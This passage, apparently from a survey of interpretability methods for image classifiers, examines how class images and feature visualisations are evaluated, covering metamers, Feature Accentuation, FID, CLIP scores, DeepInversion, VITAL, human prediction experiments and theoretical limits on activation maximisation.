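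The match was usually very close, with correlations near 1. Each layer computes its activations only from earlier layers, so a match at one layer carries through to the output. But the layers before the chosen one generally respond differently to the two images.

People then tried to sort the metamers into 16 categories. They did well on metamers from early layers, because these look much like the original photographs. They did little better than guessing on metamers from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten image networks in the two main experiments, including five trained on larger datasets than ImageNet. The networks still recognised the metamers as easily as the photographs.

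Suppose we ran the activation similarity check on a metamer of a typical cat photograph. From the matched layer onwards, its activations would be nearly the same as the photograph's, so its rescaled similarity to other cats would be about 1. In earlier layers, the similarity would probably be much lower. The class images from the Fourier search show a weaker version of this pattern, with low similarity in the early layers and higher similarity in the late ones. Agreement in the late layers therefore doesn't mean that a person can learn anything from looking at the image. DeepInversion's unrecognisable dogs, which were in the right clusters, may be another example.

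Metamers are still faithful, though unreadable, like the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found. The network responds to metamers as it does to the photograph, so they correctly show how much information it has discarded by that layer.

Later studies suggest that only some of the images that produce similar responses in a late layer are unreadable. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares metamers with images from a search that doesn't use gradients. Late-layer metamers from ordinary networks were again hard to interpret, measured by how well other networks could classify them. Images from the gradient-free search were much easier to classify, even though they were further from the original photograph. The search method therefore affects how readable the images are, even when the layer and the photograph stay the same.

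Feather and colleagues also found that people were better at recognising the metamers that other networks recognised. This suggests that each network discards some information in its own way, beyond what the task requires. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) builds on this by matching activations in several networks, switching between them every few steps. Late-layer metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable, but those made with several networks could look natural.

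Class images could be made in the same way, using several classifiers. They would probably be easier to read, but they would show what the classifiers have in common and might lose the peculiarities of the one we are studying. The remaining features might not be part of the object either, because classifiers trained on the same photographs may all have learned to use the grass.

### Starting from a photograph

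*Feature Accentuation*, whose method exaggerates whatever excites a chosen unit in a photograph, tries to keep the image on a natural route from the start. If x₀ is the photograph, the search begins there and maximises

s(τ(x)) − λ‖φ_l(τ(x)) − φ_l(τ(x₀))‖

Here s is the activation of the chosen unit, φ_l gives the activations in layer l, and τ is a random crop with added noise. The second term penalises differences between the image's activations and the photograph's. The program applies the same crop and noise to both images, so a difference in position can't be mistaken for a difference in content. Each step averages over 16 such transformations.

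The layer where the penalty is applied strongly affects the result. A penalty on the pixels allows only faint patterns spread over the image, while a penalty in a deep layer lets the search add strange new objects. A penalty in an early layer works best and mostly strengthens details already in the photograph.

The researchers measured the Pearson correlation between the activations of each accentuated image and those of photographs of the target class, and averaged it over all layers. The accentuated images correlated more strongly with the photographs than ordinary visualisations did. They also correlated more strongly with the photographs than the photographs did with each other, and the researchers call such images "supernatural".

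A generated image can score higher than real photographs if it exaggerates what the class has in common. Suppose the activations for each photograph are the sum of a part shared by the whole class and an unrelated part of its own, with equal variances. Two photographs then have a correlation of 1/2. Doubling the shared part in one of them raises the correlation to 2 / √(5 × 2), or about 0.63. The exaggerated image is then more similar to the photographs than they are to each other, but the exaggeration also makes it atypical of the class.

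The good score is also partly a result of the method's design, because the search starts from a real photograph and the penalty keeps the image's activations close to that photograph's. With a very large λ, the image would hardly change and would score about as well as any photograph while revealing nothing about the classifier. In the experiments, an intermediate penalty gave the best results. A strong penalty gave excellent similarity in early layers but lower similarity in later ones, and no penalty gave something closer to an ordinary visualisation.

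When interpreting an accentuated image, we should look at what changed from the original. For example, if we start from an image of a mower on a lawn and raise the "lawn mower" logit, grass that becomes thicker or appears on bare ground is evidence that the classifier responds to grass. The mere presence of grass is not, because the original image already contained it.

Even a large change to an image can mislead. The researchers took a photograph of an iguana and raised the logits that the photograph had suppressed most, including "school bus". The search changed the photograph considerably, and a viewer might think that the classifier had detected traces of a bus in the iguana. By contrast, an image that already shows the target perfectly would hardly change. To deal with both cases, the researchers hide the parts of the accentuated image that mattered little to the unit in the original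 photograph. They judge importance against a large set of photographs, because a heatmap scaled to a single image always makes something look important.

They acknowledge that realistic images aren't necessarily good explanations. Revealing a spurious feature may also require an image far from the original photograph, which the penalty discourages.

A small human study suggests that the method has some practical value. Participants saw a photograph that activated a hidden feature for unclear reasons, then chose which of two similar photographs would also activate it. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with top-activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but the standard errors are about five percentage points, twice the gap between accentuated images and top-activating photographs.

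## Scores that compare sets of generated and real images

The activation similarity check is slow to compute, even for a handful of classes. Papers on new visualisation methods usually report simpler scores that summarise a set of class images in one number. Görgün and colleagues used several of these scores to compare VITAL with MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave in the image, and with DeepInversion, which matches statistics of real images.

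### The classifier's own accuracy

The most basic score is the share of generated images that the classifier assigns to the intended class, which measures whether the search succeeded. ResNet-50 assigned only 29.4% of MACO's images and 21.3% of images from the Fourier search to the intended class, although both methods maximise that class's logit. Görgün and colleagues attribute the low scores to irrelevant features that mislead the network. Another possible reason is that MACO's search scores random crops, while the test uses the whole image.

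A high score is little evidence that the generated images are faithful, because fooling images also score highly, though a low score is a useful warning. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) tested this with DeepDream, a search that uses only simple penalties as its prior. ResNet-50 gave the intended label to every image DeepDream made for it, but four other ImageNet classifiers recognised between 6.7% and 28.0% of the same images.

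### Recognition by other networks

Testing the images on other classifiers helps identify patterns that activate only one network. Yin and colleagues' method, DeepInversion, did much better than DeepDream on this test. The other four classifiers recognised between 80.1% and 94.4% of DeepInversion's images.

Classifiers trained on the same photographs may all rely on the same spurious feature, such as grass, and classify a picture of a lawn as a lawn mower. Görgün and colleagues therefore used CLIP, which was trained on captioned images instead of ImageNet labels. They put each class name into 80 templates to make sentences such as "a photo of a tiger", and averaged CLIP's embeddings of the sentences for each class. They then assigned each image to the class whose average was closest to the image's embedding.

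CLIP recognised 69.1% of real photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly. Generated images of a class can score higher than photographs because they can be more typical of the class. For one vision transformer, CLIP recognised 68.2% of VITAL's images and 64.8% of the photographs.

Like the CLIP scores for DEXTER, the test measures whether CLIP matches an image to its class, not whether the image is faithful to the classifier. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) makes a similar criticism of written explanations chosen by their CLIP similarity to an image. It proposes measuring how the class logit changes when the classifier's features move in the direction a text describes.

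Results for the same method also differ between research groups. Fel and colleagues reported that six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the images MACO made for a revised ResNet. In the later comparison, ResNet-50 recognised fewer than a third of the MACO images made for it. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, and size can have a large effect. When Görgün and colleagues increased the width of MACO's images from 224 to 1,024 pixels, ResNet-50's accuracy on them fell to 2.1%, although the researchers found the larger images easier to read.

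### The Fréchet inception distance

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares the activations that two sets of images cause in a fixed network. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it to evaluate image generators. The usual network is Inception-V3, trained on ImageNet, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers called features. *WorldForge V2* (2026), a paper on video generation, still uses the same features. The formula is

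FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated images. The covariance matrices Σ_r and Σ_g record how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Lower FID is better, and it is zero when the two sets have the same averages and covariances.

With only one feature, the formula reduces to

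FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in photographs. A set of generated images with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an FID of 2.25. So does a set with an average of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The images in the first set are too alike, while those in the second are varied but excite the feature too strongly. Precision and recall separate these failures. As *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) defines them, precision is the fraction of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the fraction of the real range that the generated images cover.

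The number of images also affects FID. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) reports that one face generator's FID was 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. Using another software library's copy of Inception-V3 lowered the score further, to 3.69.

Studies of class images use much smaller samples. Fel and colleagues calculated FID from 500 class images, and Görgün and colleagues made three images for each of 1,000 classes. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million separate entries, so samples this small can only give a rough estimate of it. Comparing FIDs is safest within a single study.

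FID can also improve without any visible change in quality. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated 250,000 candidate images for each of several datasets and adjusted the probability of selecting each candidate until a sample of 50,000 had a low FID. On five datasets (one with smaller samples), FID fell by between 42% and 72%. The selected images did not look obviously better, and FIDs calculated from CLIP's features fell by only 4% to 11%.

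This was possible because Inception-V3 computes its scores for the ImageNet classes from its features in one simple step. A set of images can get a good FID largely by exciting the same classes as the photographs do. Methods that search for ImageNet class images may have an unfair advantage here, since they optimise something very similar. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend confirming any improvement with a network that wasn't trained on ImageNet.

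FID also does not take class labels into account, so shuffling the labels on a set of 1,000 class images would not change the FID of the whole set.

### How DeepInversion works

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel's activations. During training, these layers keep running estimates of each channel's mean and variance over the training images. These estimates remain in the finished network as a summary of how photographs activate it, and DeepInversion uses them as its prior.

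The search starts from noise and minimises

−log P(c | x) + R(x) + α Σ_l ( ‖m_l(x) − M_l‖ + ‖v_l(x) − V_l‖ )

The first term rewards images that the classifier assigns to class c, and R(x) penalises rough or extreme pixel values. For each layer l, m_l and v_l are the channel means and variances for the generated images, M_l and V_l are the stored values, and α sets the weight of the match.

The program optimises a batch of images together and calculates m_l and v_l over the whole batch, so one image can have more green than average if another has less. With a batch of one, each image alone has to match the average of the whole training set. In Görgün and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, reducing the batch from 64 images to one raised the FID from 36 to 124 and lowered CLIP's recognition from 29.9% to 4.7%. The classifier's own accuracy stayed at 100%, so it did not reflect the decline.

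Yin and colleagues note that DeepInversion generates suitable surroundings, such as clouds around a balloon and water around a catamaran. The stored statistics are the same for every class, so they can't specify that catamarans belong on water. This makes the water better evidence about the classifier than it would be if the images came from a generator trained on photographs. However, matching the statistics may still require a certain amount of blue texture somewhere in the batch, and a catamaran image may be where adding it increases the loss least.

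### How VITAL works

VITAL, which Görgün and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, doesn't maximise the logit. To make a class image, it follows these steps:

1. Choose 50 random training photographs of the class.
2. Run them through the classifier and record the activations in several layers.
3. Sort the activations of each channel by size, and average the sorted lists over the 50 photographs.
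4. Start from a random image, and sort its activations in the same way.
5. Change the pixels to bring the image's sorted lists closer to the averages, and repeat from the sorting step.

In symbols, the search minimises

Σ_l average over k and j of ( a_lkj(x) − r_lkj )²

where a_lkj(x) is the j-th smallest activation of channel k in layer l, and r_lkj is the average of the same quantity over the photographs. The program also adds small penalties for rough or extreme pixel values. Because sorting ignores position, VITAL would treat the two ear patterns in the earlier example as a perfect match.

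The class unit doesn't appear in this formula. If someone swapped the weights of ResNet-50's "tiger" and "apiary" units, the network would call tigers apiaries, but VITAL's image for "tiger" would stay the same because the photographs labelled "tiger" and the earlier layers wouldn't have changed. The image can therefore show how the network represents photographs of tigers, but not how the class unit uses that representation.

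### How the scores disagree

These are the results for ResNet-50. The accuracy columns show the percentage of images that each network assigned to the intended class:

| Images | ResNet-50 | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier search | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not given | not given | 69.1% |

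DeepInversion and VITAL do better than the older methods on all three scores. DeepInversion has a better FID than VITAL, but CLIP recognises more than twice as many of VITAL's images as of DeepInversion's.

VITAL's averaging may explain part of this. It steers each image towards the centre of its class, so the set has too little variety within classes, and FID penalises missing variety. Görgün and colleagues' tests with fewer reference photographs fit this explanation. An average of five photographs keeps more of their individual differences than an average of 50. Using five instead of 50 improved VITAL's FID from 59 to 40 but lowered CLIP's recognition from 66.6% to 57.6%. Choosing the settings by FID would therefore have favoured images that CLIP recognised less often.

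For DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, DeepInversion had the best FID of any method, 0.20, but CLIP recognised only 10.0% of its images. For one of the vision transformers, MACO's FID was 2,319. A range this large suggests that the FID values aren't on the same scale.

The main paper says that all its FIDs use features from ResNet-50, but the supplement by Görgün and colleagues shows that the main table used the features of whichever network the images were made for. The supplement also gives the FIDs with ResNet-50's features:

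| Images for DenseNet-121 | FID, DenseNet-121 features | FID, ResNet-50 features | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier search | 1.63 | 409.89 | 4.9% |
| MACO | 1.80 | 418.60 | 9.3% |
| DeepInversion | 0.20 | 93.26 | 10.0% |
| VITAL | 0.27 | 79.40 | 58.7% |

FID depends on the size of the features. If a network's activations were all ten times larger, every FID would be 100 times larger. DeepInversion's FID of 0.20 therefore doesn't mean that its images are almost indistinguishable from photographs.

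The ranking also changes with the features, with DeepInversion ahead on DenseNet-121's and VITAL ahead on ResNet-50's. This may be because DeepInversion matched statistics inside DenseNet-121 that another network doesn't fully share. VITAL matched activations inside DenseNet-121 too, so the first column isn't a neutral test of either method. The second column is fairer, but ResNet-50 was also trained on ImageNet.

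An FID between two sets of real photographs would show how much of each score, such as VITAL's 59 or DeepInversion's 36, comes from the limited number of images.

### Training a new network on generated images

Another test is to train a new network only on generated images and measure its accuracy on real photographs. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, proposed this as a test of generators and found that FID didn't predict the accuracy. Better generators have since raised the scores. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reports 69.24% accuracy on ImageNet using images from a fine-tuned diffusion model. *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026) uses a similar test with 100 ImageNet classes.

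The test might show how much of a classifier's knowledge its class images contain. Yin and colleagues used DeepInversion to make 140,000 images from a ResNet-50 that was 77.26% accurate, then trained a new network of the same design on them. After 250 training passes, with some extra mixing of images, the new network was 73.8% accurate on real photographs.

Much of that accuracy may come from how the new network learned. It didn't learn from the intended class labels. Instead, it learned to imitate the original network's probabilities for all 1,000 classes on each image. The original network, or teacher, could therefore pass on a lot of information even through images that were poor pictures of their class. Yin and colleagues compared several sources of images over 90 passes:

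| Images shown to both networks | Number of images | New network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 215,000 | 76.1% |
| MS COCO photographs | 127,000 | 72.3% |
| DeepInversion images | 140,000 | 68.0% |
| BigGAN images | 215,000 | 64.0% |

The photographs in MS COCO, a separate dataset, were not chosen to illustrate the ImageNet classes, but they still worked better than DeepInversion's class images. A high score therefore shows that the images elicit many of the teacher's responses, but not that a "lawn mower" image faithfully shows what the mower unit responds to.

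However, the new network's accuracy does depend on the images. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 with a 95.4% accurate teacher, the new network reached 13.6% accuracy with images optimised only for their class, 30.0% with DeepDream images and 91.4% with DeepInversion images.

A stricter test would withhold the teacher's probabilities and use only the intended labels, as Ravuri and Vinyals did. Images with the faithful but unreadable patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found could still score well on this test, though they might score poorly with CLIP.

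But even the stricter test might miss unfaithful details. If a generator adds grass to every mower, the new network may learn to use grass, which would help it recognise mowers in most real photographs. Testing both networks on photographs of mowers in garages could reveal the problem. If the original network recognised those mowers and the new one didn't, the class images had probably made grass look more important than it was to the original network.

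### When real images are part of the method

Comparing class images with photographs is less informative about the classifier when the visualisation method itself uses photographs. A method that returned one of the 50 reference photographs of the class would show nothing about what the classifier had learned. Yet its images would have an excellent FID, and CLIP would recognise about 69% of them, a higher share than for VITAL's images.

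Most methods use real images to some extent, but MACO and DeepInversion use only statistics of ImageNet as a whole, which are the same for every class. VITAL uses photographs of the class itself, so we should expect its visualisations to resemble that class whether or not the class unit has learned anything sensible.

Fel and colleagues excluded methods with learned priors from their comparison because such priors inevitably improve FID. They also acknowledge that an image may have to differ from natural images to reveal a spurious feature, which would worsen its score.

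For VITAL on ResNet-50, the classifier's own accuracy is circular too. The logits depend only on each channel's average, which sorting doesn't change. If a VITAL image perfectly matched the sorted activations in the last hidden layer, its logits would be

z_c(x) = (1/50) Σ_m z_c(r_m)

where r_1 to r_50 are the reference photographs. The image would get the average logits of 50 photographs of the class. Averaging reduces the influence of the photographs that the classifier gets wrong, so nearly perfect accuracy isn't surprising. It mainly shows that the matching worked.

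Görgün and colleagues' case for VITAL rests partly on how well CLIP and people, neither of which took part in making the images, recognise them. This is good evidence that the images are readable, and for ResNet-50 the gap between 29.9% and 66.6% is too large to dismiss. But the copied photographs would pass the same test. Independent recognition rules out patterns that excite only one network, but the recognisable content could still have come from the reference images.

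Relevance weighting, as in the agaric images, addresses the objection more directly because it makes the result depend on the class unit. But the class images in the tables above didn't use these weights, so VITAL's high scores are for the version its developers consider less faithful.

The unweighted version could also serve a more modest purpose. Like a metamer, an image that matches late activations could show what information the network keeps. This would help show what the classifier represents in typical photographs, though not what the class unit depends on. But VITAL also matches early layers, which have discarded much less information, so some colours and textures probably come straight from the photographs.

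### Controls for VITAL

The supplement includes some partial controls. Görgün and colleagues replaced the training photographs with photographs from the test set, and in other runs they contaminated the references with images from outside the class:

| Reference images | ResNet-50 | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 training photographs | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| Test photographs | 99.3% | 65.9 | 61.6% |
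| With 5 outsiders | 100.0% | 72.7 | 61.0% |
| With 10 outsiders | 99.8% | 86.7 | 56.2% |
| With 20 outsiders | 99.9% | 113.3 | 47.3% |

The test photographs show that VITAL doesn't depend on images the classifier has already seen. They don't remove the circularity, because new photographs of mowers have the same subject and usually a similar grass background. Held-out photographs would be more useful for detecting copies, because they would show whether VITAL's images are much closer to their own 50 references than to other photographs of the class.

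The outsiders provide stronger evidence of where the images' content comes from. The classifier was the same in every row, yet the images became steadily harder for CLIP to recognise. Some of the content must therefore come from VITAL's references. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, probably because the remaining photographs still gave the intended class the highest average logit.

A more revealing test would replace all the reference photographs with those of another class, for example by making a "lawn mower" image from 50 photographs of tractors. Without relevance weights, the method would make its usual tractor image. If it still made a complete tractor with the weights, that would suggest that the references still dominate. If the image showed only the wheels and grass, that would suggest that the weights select what the mower unit responds to, which we could confirm by editing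 those features in photographs.

Another control would be to add an irrelevant mark, such as a small purple square, to all 50 references, after checking that it doesn't affect the "lawn mower" logit. If the square appeared in the class image, the method would be copying something that the class unit ignores. Relevance weighting should remove the square.

We could also keep the photographs and change the network, for example to one trained on mowers against random backgrounds. A randomly initialised network would be a useful baseline. If VITAL's images from an untrained ResNet-50 were nearly as recognisable to CLIP, most of the 66.6% would have come from the photographs and the network's architecture rather than from anything the classifier had learned.

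## Predicting the classifier's response to real images

Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict its response to a new photograph. We can test this by showing people an explanation of the unit, then a new photograph, and comparing their predictions with the unit's actual response. If the class image for "lawn mower" contains grass that the classifier ignores, people who trust the image will predict too strong a response to photographs of lawns, and the comparison will reveal the error.

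### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such experiment on units inside a network. They used GoogLeNet and the 2017 Fourier search, and treated each channel as one unit by averaging its activation over all positions. Each trial went as follows:

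1. The participant sees nine reference images that excite the channel strongly and nine that excite it very weakly.
2. Between them are two new photographs, one from near the top of the channel's range and one from the bottom.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they think excites the channel more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen shows the right answer.

The reference images were either synthetic or photographs. The two images to choose between were always photographs. Ten people who knew about neural networks completed the first experiment, which covered 45 channels:

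| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 92 ± 2% |
| Synthetic images | 82 ± 4% |
| None | Close to 50% |

The margins are two standard errors. The synthetic images clearly helped, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs. When people answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more often very confident with photographs.

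The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, whose accuracy was 91 ± 3% with photographs and 72 ± 4% with synthetic images. With only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy was 73 ± 4% for photographs and 64 ± 5% for synthetic images. Papers often show a single visualisation per unit, so their readers' accuracy may be closer to the 64% than to the 82%.

Experts did no better than other participants in the second experiment. In the first, the researchers included some channels whose visualisations looked especially clear, but photographs were still more helpful for those.

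One objection is that reference photographs have an unfair advantage when the new images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how a network treats natural images, so this is the right test. That seems fair, but a participant can answer correctly without knowing what the channel responds to. If a channel responds to feathers and all nine reference photographs show birds, a participant can pick the new photograph with a bird in it because of the beak or the sky.

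The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as photographs did. The researchers tried stopping the search once the activations matched those from photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any meaningful features.

Photographs weren't better for every channel. For one channel, four of the ten participants answered correctly with synthetic images and nine with photographs, while for another the result was reversed. This is some reason to look at both kinds of image, although ten answers per channel is very little data.

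### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. If so, synthetic images should be particularly good at showing which part of a photograph causes the response. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 18 channels of GoogLeNet.

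They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and covered part of it with a plain square, 90 pixels wide. They tried every position for the square and kept two copies of the photograph, one with the lowest activation and one with the highest. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. Fifty online participants took part in each of five conditions:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
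|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images | Between 66 ± 3% and 67 ± 5% |

In the blurred photographs, only the patch that affected the channel most was sharp. Even this strong hint gave no better results than the other reference images.

All the explanations helped a little. If a person knows the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is

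k + (1 − k)/2

An accuracy of 60% then corresponds to k = 20%, and 67% to k = 34%. By this rough measure, people needed the synthetic images to solve about one in seven of all trials.

People scored above 50% without being shown an explanation because photographs usually have a main object, and covering it tends to affect the classifier's response. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object gave a score of 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose hidden region varied less in colour and brightness. The two researchers who had designed the task also took it and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

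Given the margins of error, synthetic images could be a few points better than photographs at showing causes. But if optimisation isolated causes as well as the argument suggests, the difference should be larger. The task may also have been too hard for any explanation to help much, because a square of fixed size can hide half of the important feature, or several features at once. Accuracy did tend to rise when the two squares differed more in their effect on the activation.

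Photographs were ten points ahead of generated images in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, but had no lead here. One possible reason is that shared context, such as the sky behind a bird, helps people match whole photographs but doesn't show them which part of the image the channel responds to.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for nine networks, with more than 1,900 people. The networks included GoogLeNet, an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50, larger and newer designs such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers, and two networks trained on 400 million captioned images. They chose 84 units at random from each network.

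With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Larger networks and larger datasets didn't improve their accuracy, and people did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every network tested with both. The researchers didn't make synthetic images for the vision transformers because they couldn't get readable ones with a procedure they considered justified. All the synthetic images came from versions of the Fourier search, so the results may not hold for MACO or for methods with trained generators.

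People did much better with synthetic images from the robust ResNet-50 than with those from the ordinary one. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' finding that robust networks give more recognisable images, and shows that the recognisable content helps somewhat with prediction. Photographs were far more helpful, even for the robust network.

All these results come from the photographs that activate a unit most or least strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried less extreme photographs for two of the networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on captioned images. They drew these from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and made a matching change at the bottom. About 12,800 of ImageNet's training photographs activate a unit more strongly than a photograph at the 99th percentile does, but most activate it far less.

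This small change brought accuracy with synthetic images close to 50%. Accuracy with photographs also fell sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers tested only photographs. So even the people who scored 80% on the easy task seem to have learned mainly about extreme cases, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what a unit responds to in typical photographs.

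A unit might respond strongly to one thing and less strongly to another, which would make the harder task unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations, found none, and concluded that the unit probably behaves in much the same way at both levels. This evidence is weak because the neuron that Oikarinen and Weng found, which responded strongly to skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals, could also have a smooth distribution.

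When people used photographs as references, the answers they rated with more confidence were more often correct for almost every network. With synthetic images, this was true of two networks at most, so readers also have little reason to trust their confidence when they judge from them.

### Ratings are not predictions

Asking people whether a visualisation makes sense is easier than testing whether it helps them predict activations, but the two methods can give different results. Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive they found the synthetic images as explanations of a set of photographs. The ratings varied greatly between participants and were neutral on average, even though participants used such images to predict activations well above chance.

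Görgün and colleagues relied mostly on ratings when they tested VITAL, their method of matching the activations of real photographs. Their study had 58 participants and three parts:

- People saw a class name and a class image, and rated how well they matched from 1 to 5.
- People saw an image for a hidden unit beside crops of photographs that strongly excited the unit, and rated the match from 1 to 5.
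- People described a class image in their own words without knowing the class, and a language model measured how close each description was to the class name.

VITAL did best in all three parts. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. Its fifth-percentile similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others, so even its less successful images were fairly recognisable. The third part is the most convincing because the class name couldn't influence what people saw.

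But no part asked how the network would respond to a new photograph. The parts with class images measure recognisability, not faithfulness.

The part that uses hidden units is closer to the network's behaviour, but it favours VITAL because VITAL uses the same kind of crops as references when it generates an image.

Görgün and colleagues also had people choose between options, following Zimmermann and colleagues, and VITAL again did best. Such choices are better evidence than ratings if one option is objectively right. The important comparison is then between VITAL's images and the photographic crops, because synthetic images have repeatedly failed to beat photographs as explanations.

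### From hidden units to class units

Most of these experiments used hidden units, which have no names, whereas a class unit has the name of its class. That name alone is often enough for the easy version of the task. Anyone who knows that a unit stands for "lawn mower" can guess that it responds more strongly to a photograph of a mower than to one of a violin. Hiding the name doesn't help much if the class image is recognisable, since people can work out the name from it.

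A useful test for class images would therefore need harder choices. Both photographs could show mowers, with one giving a much higher logit than the other. Some participants would see only the class name, some would also see class images, and others would also see photographs. The difference in accuracy between the first two groups would measure how much the class images add.

Including photographs that separate the object from its surroundings would also help. For example, participants could choose between an empty lawn and a mower in a garage. If a generator had added the grass to the class image, people who trusted that image might wrongly pick the lawn more often than people who had only the class name. The covering task could likewise place one square over the grass and another over the handle.

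Some of the results probably carry over to class units. Photographs should remain hard to improve on as a guide to the classifier's responses, because they show the variety within a class, which a search for the strongest response tends to miss. The sizes of the effects could be quite different. Class units probably respond to a less mixed set of things than hidden units do, which should make them easier to predict, but people can already infer much of what an explanation could add from the class name.

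### What a peak and a dip leave open

These experiments tested particular methods, and a better one might help people more. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method based on activation maximisation can guarantee good predictions unless we already know a great deal about the network.

They describe a unit as a function f that turns an image x into an activation. They assume a perfect search, which no real reader has, so their reader sees the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, f_max and f_min. The reader can then use any rule to predict f(x) for a new image.

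One possible rule is to ignore the pictures and always guess the value halfway between f_min and f_max. Its error is never more than half the range:

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

If a unit's activation runs from 0 to 20, for example, a guess of 10 is never wrong by more than 10.

The first theorem states that, for neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than half the range. For any rule and any unit, there is a unit with the same peak, dip and two values for which the rule is wrong by at least that much on some input.

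The proof constructs two units that the explanation can't tell apart. Suppose an image is just one number between 0 and 1. Both units have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0.2 and their highest, 1, at x = 0.8. One unit's activation rises early and the other's rises late:

| x | Early riser | Late riser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

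The explanation is the same for both units, so any rule must give the same prediction g for both at x = 0.5. The errors, |1 − g| and |0 − g|, add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, which is half the range.

The second theorem concerns an easier question, whether f(x) is closer to the peak or to the dip. At x = 0.5, the early riser is at its peak and the late riser is at its dip. A rule has to give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

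Geirhos and colleagues then asked how much the reader would need to know about f in advance to make reliable predictions possible:

| What the reader knows about f | Can they predict f(x), even roughly? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the peak or the dip? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
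| It never changes faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is made of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that there is no guarantee, though some predictions may still succeed. Knowing that a function is convex helps somewhat, since it reduces the error that no rule can exclude from half the range to a quarter. The proof with one input requires the rate L to be at least twice the average slope between the dip and the peak. Both risers in the example climb at exactly twice that average slope.

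### The lawn mower with two inputs

The weighted sums in the table are far simpler than a real classifier, but two inputs are enough to recreate the problem of the mower and the grass. Let x₁ be how much of a mower an image shows, from 0 to 1, and let x₂ be how much of the ground is bare instead of grassy, also from 0 to 1. The activation is

f(x) = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c

Geirhos and colleagues prove the result for functions of this form. The numbers here are invented:

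- Unit A computes 0.5x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.3, so it responds mostly to the mower.
- Unit B computes 0.1x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.7, so it responds mostly to the grass.

| Image | x₁ | x₂ | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mower on grass | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mower on bare ground | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Grass alone | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Bare ground alone | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

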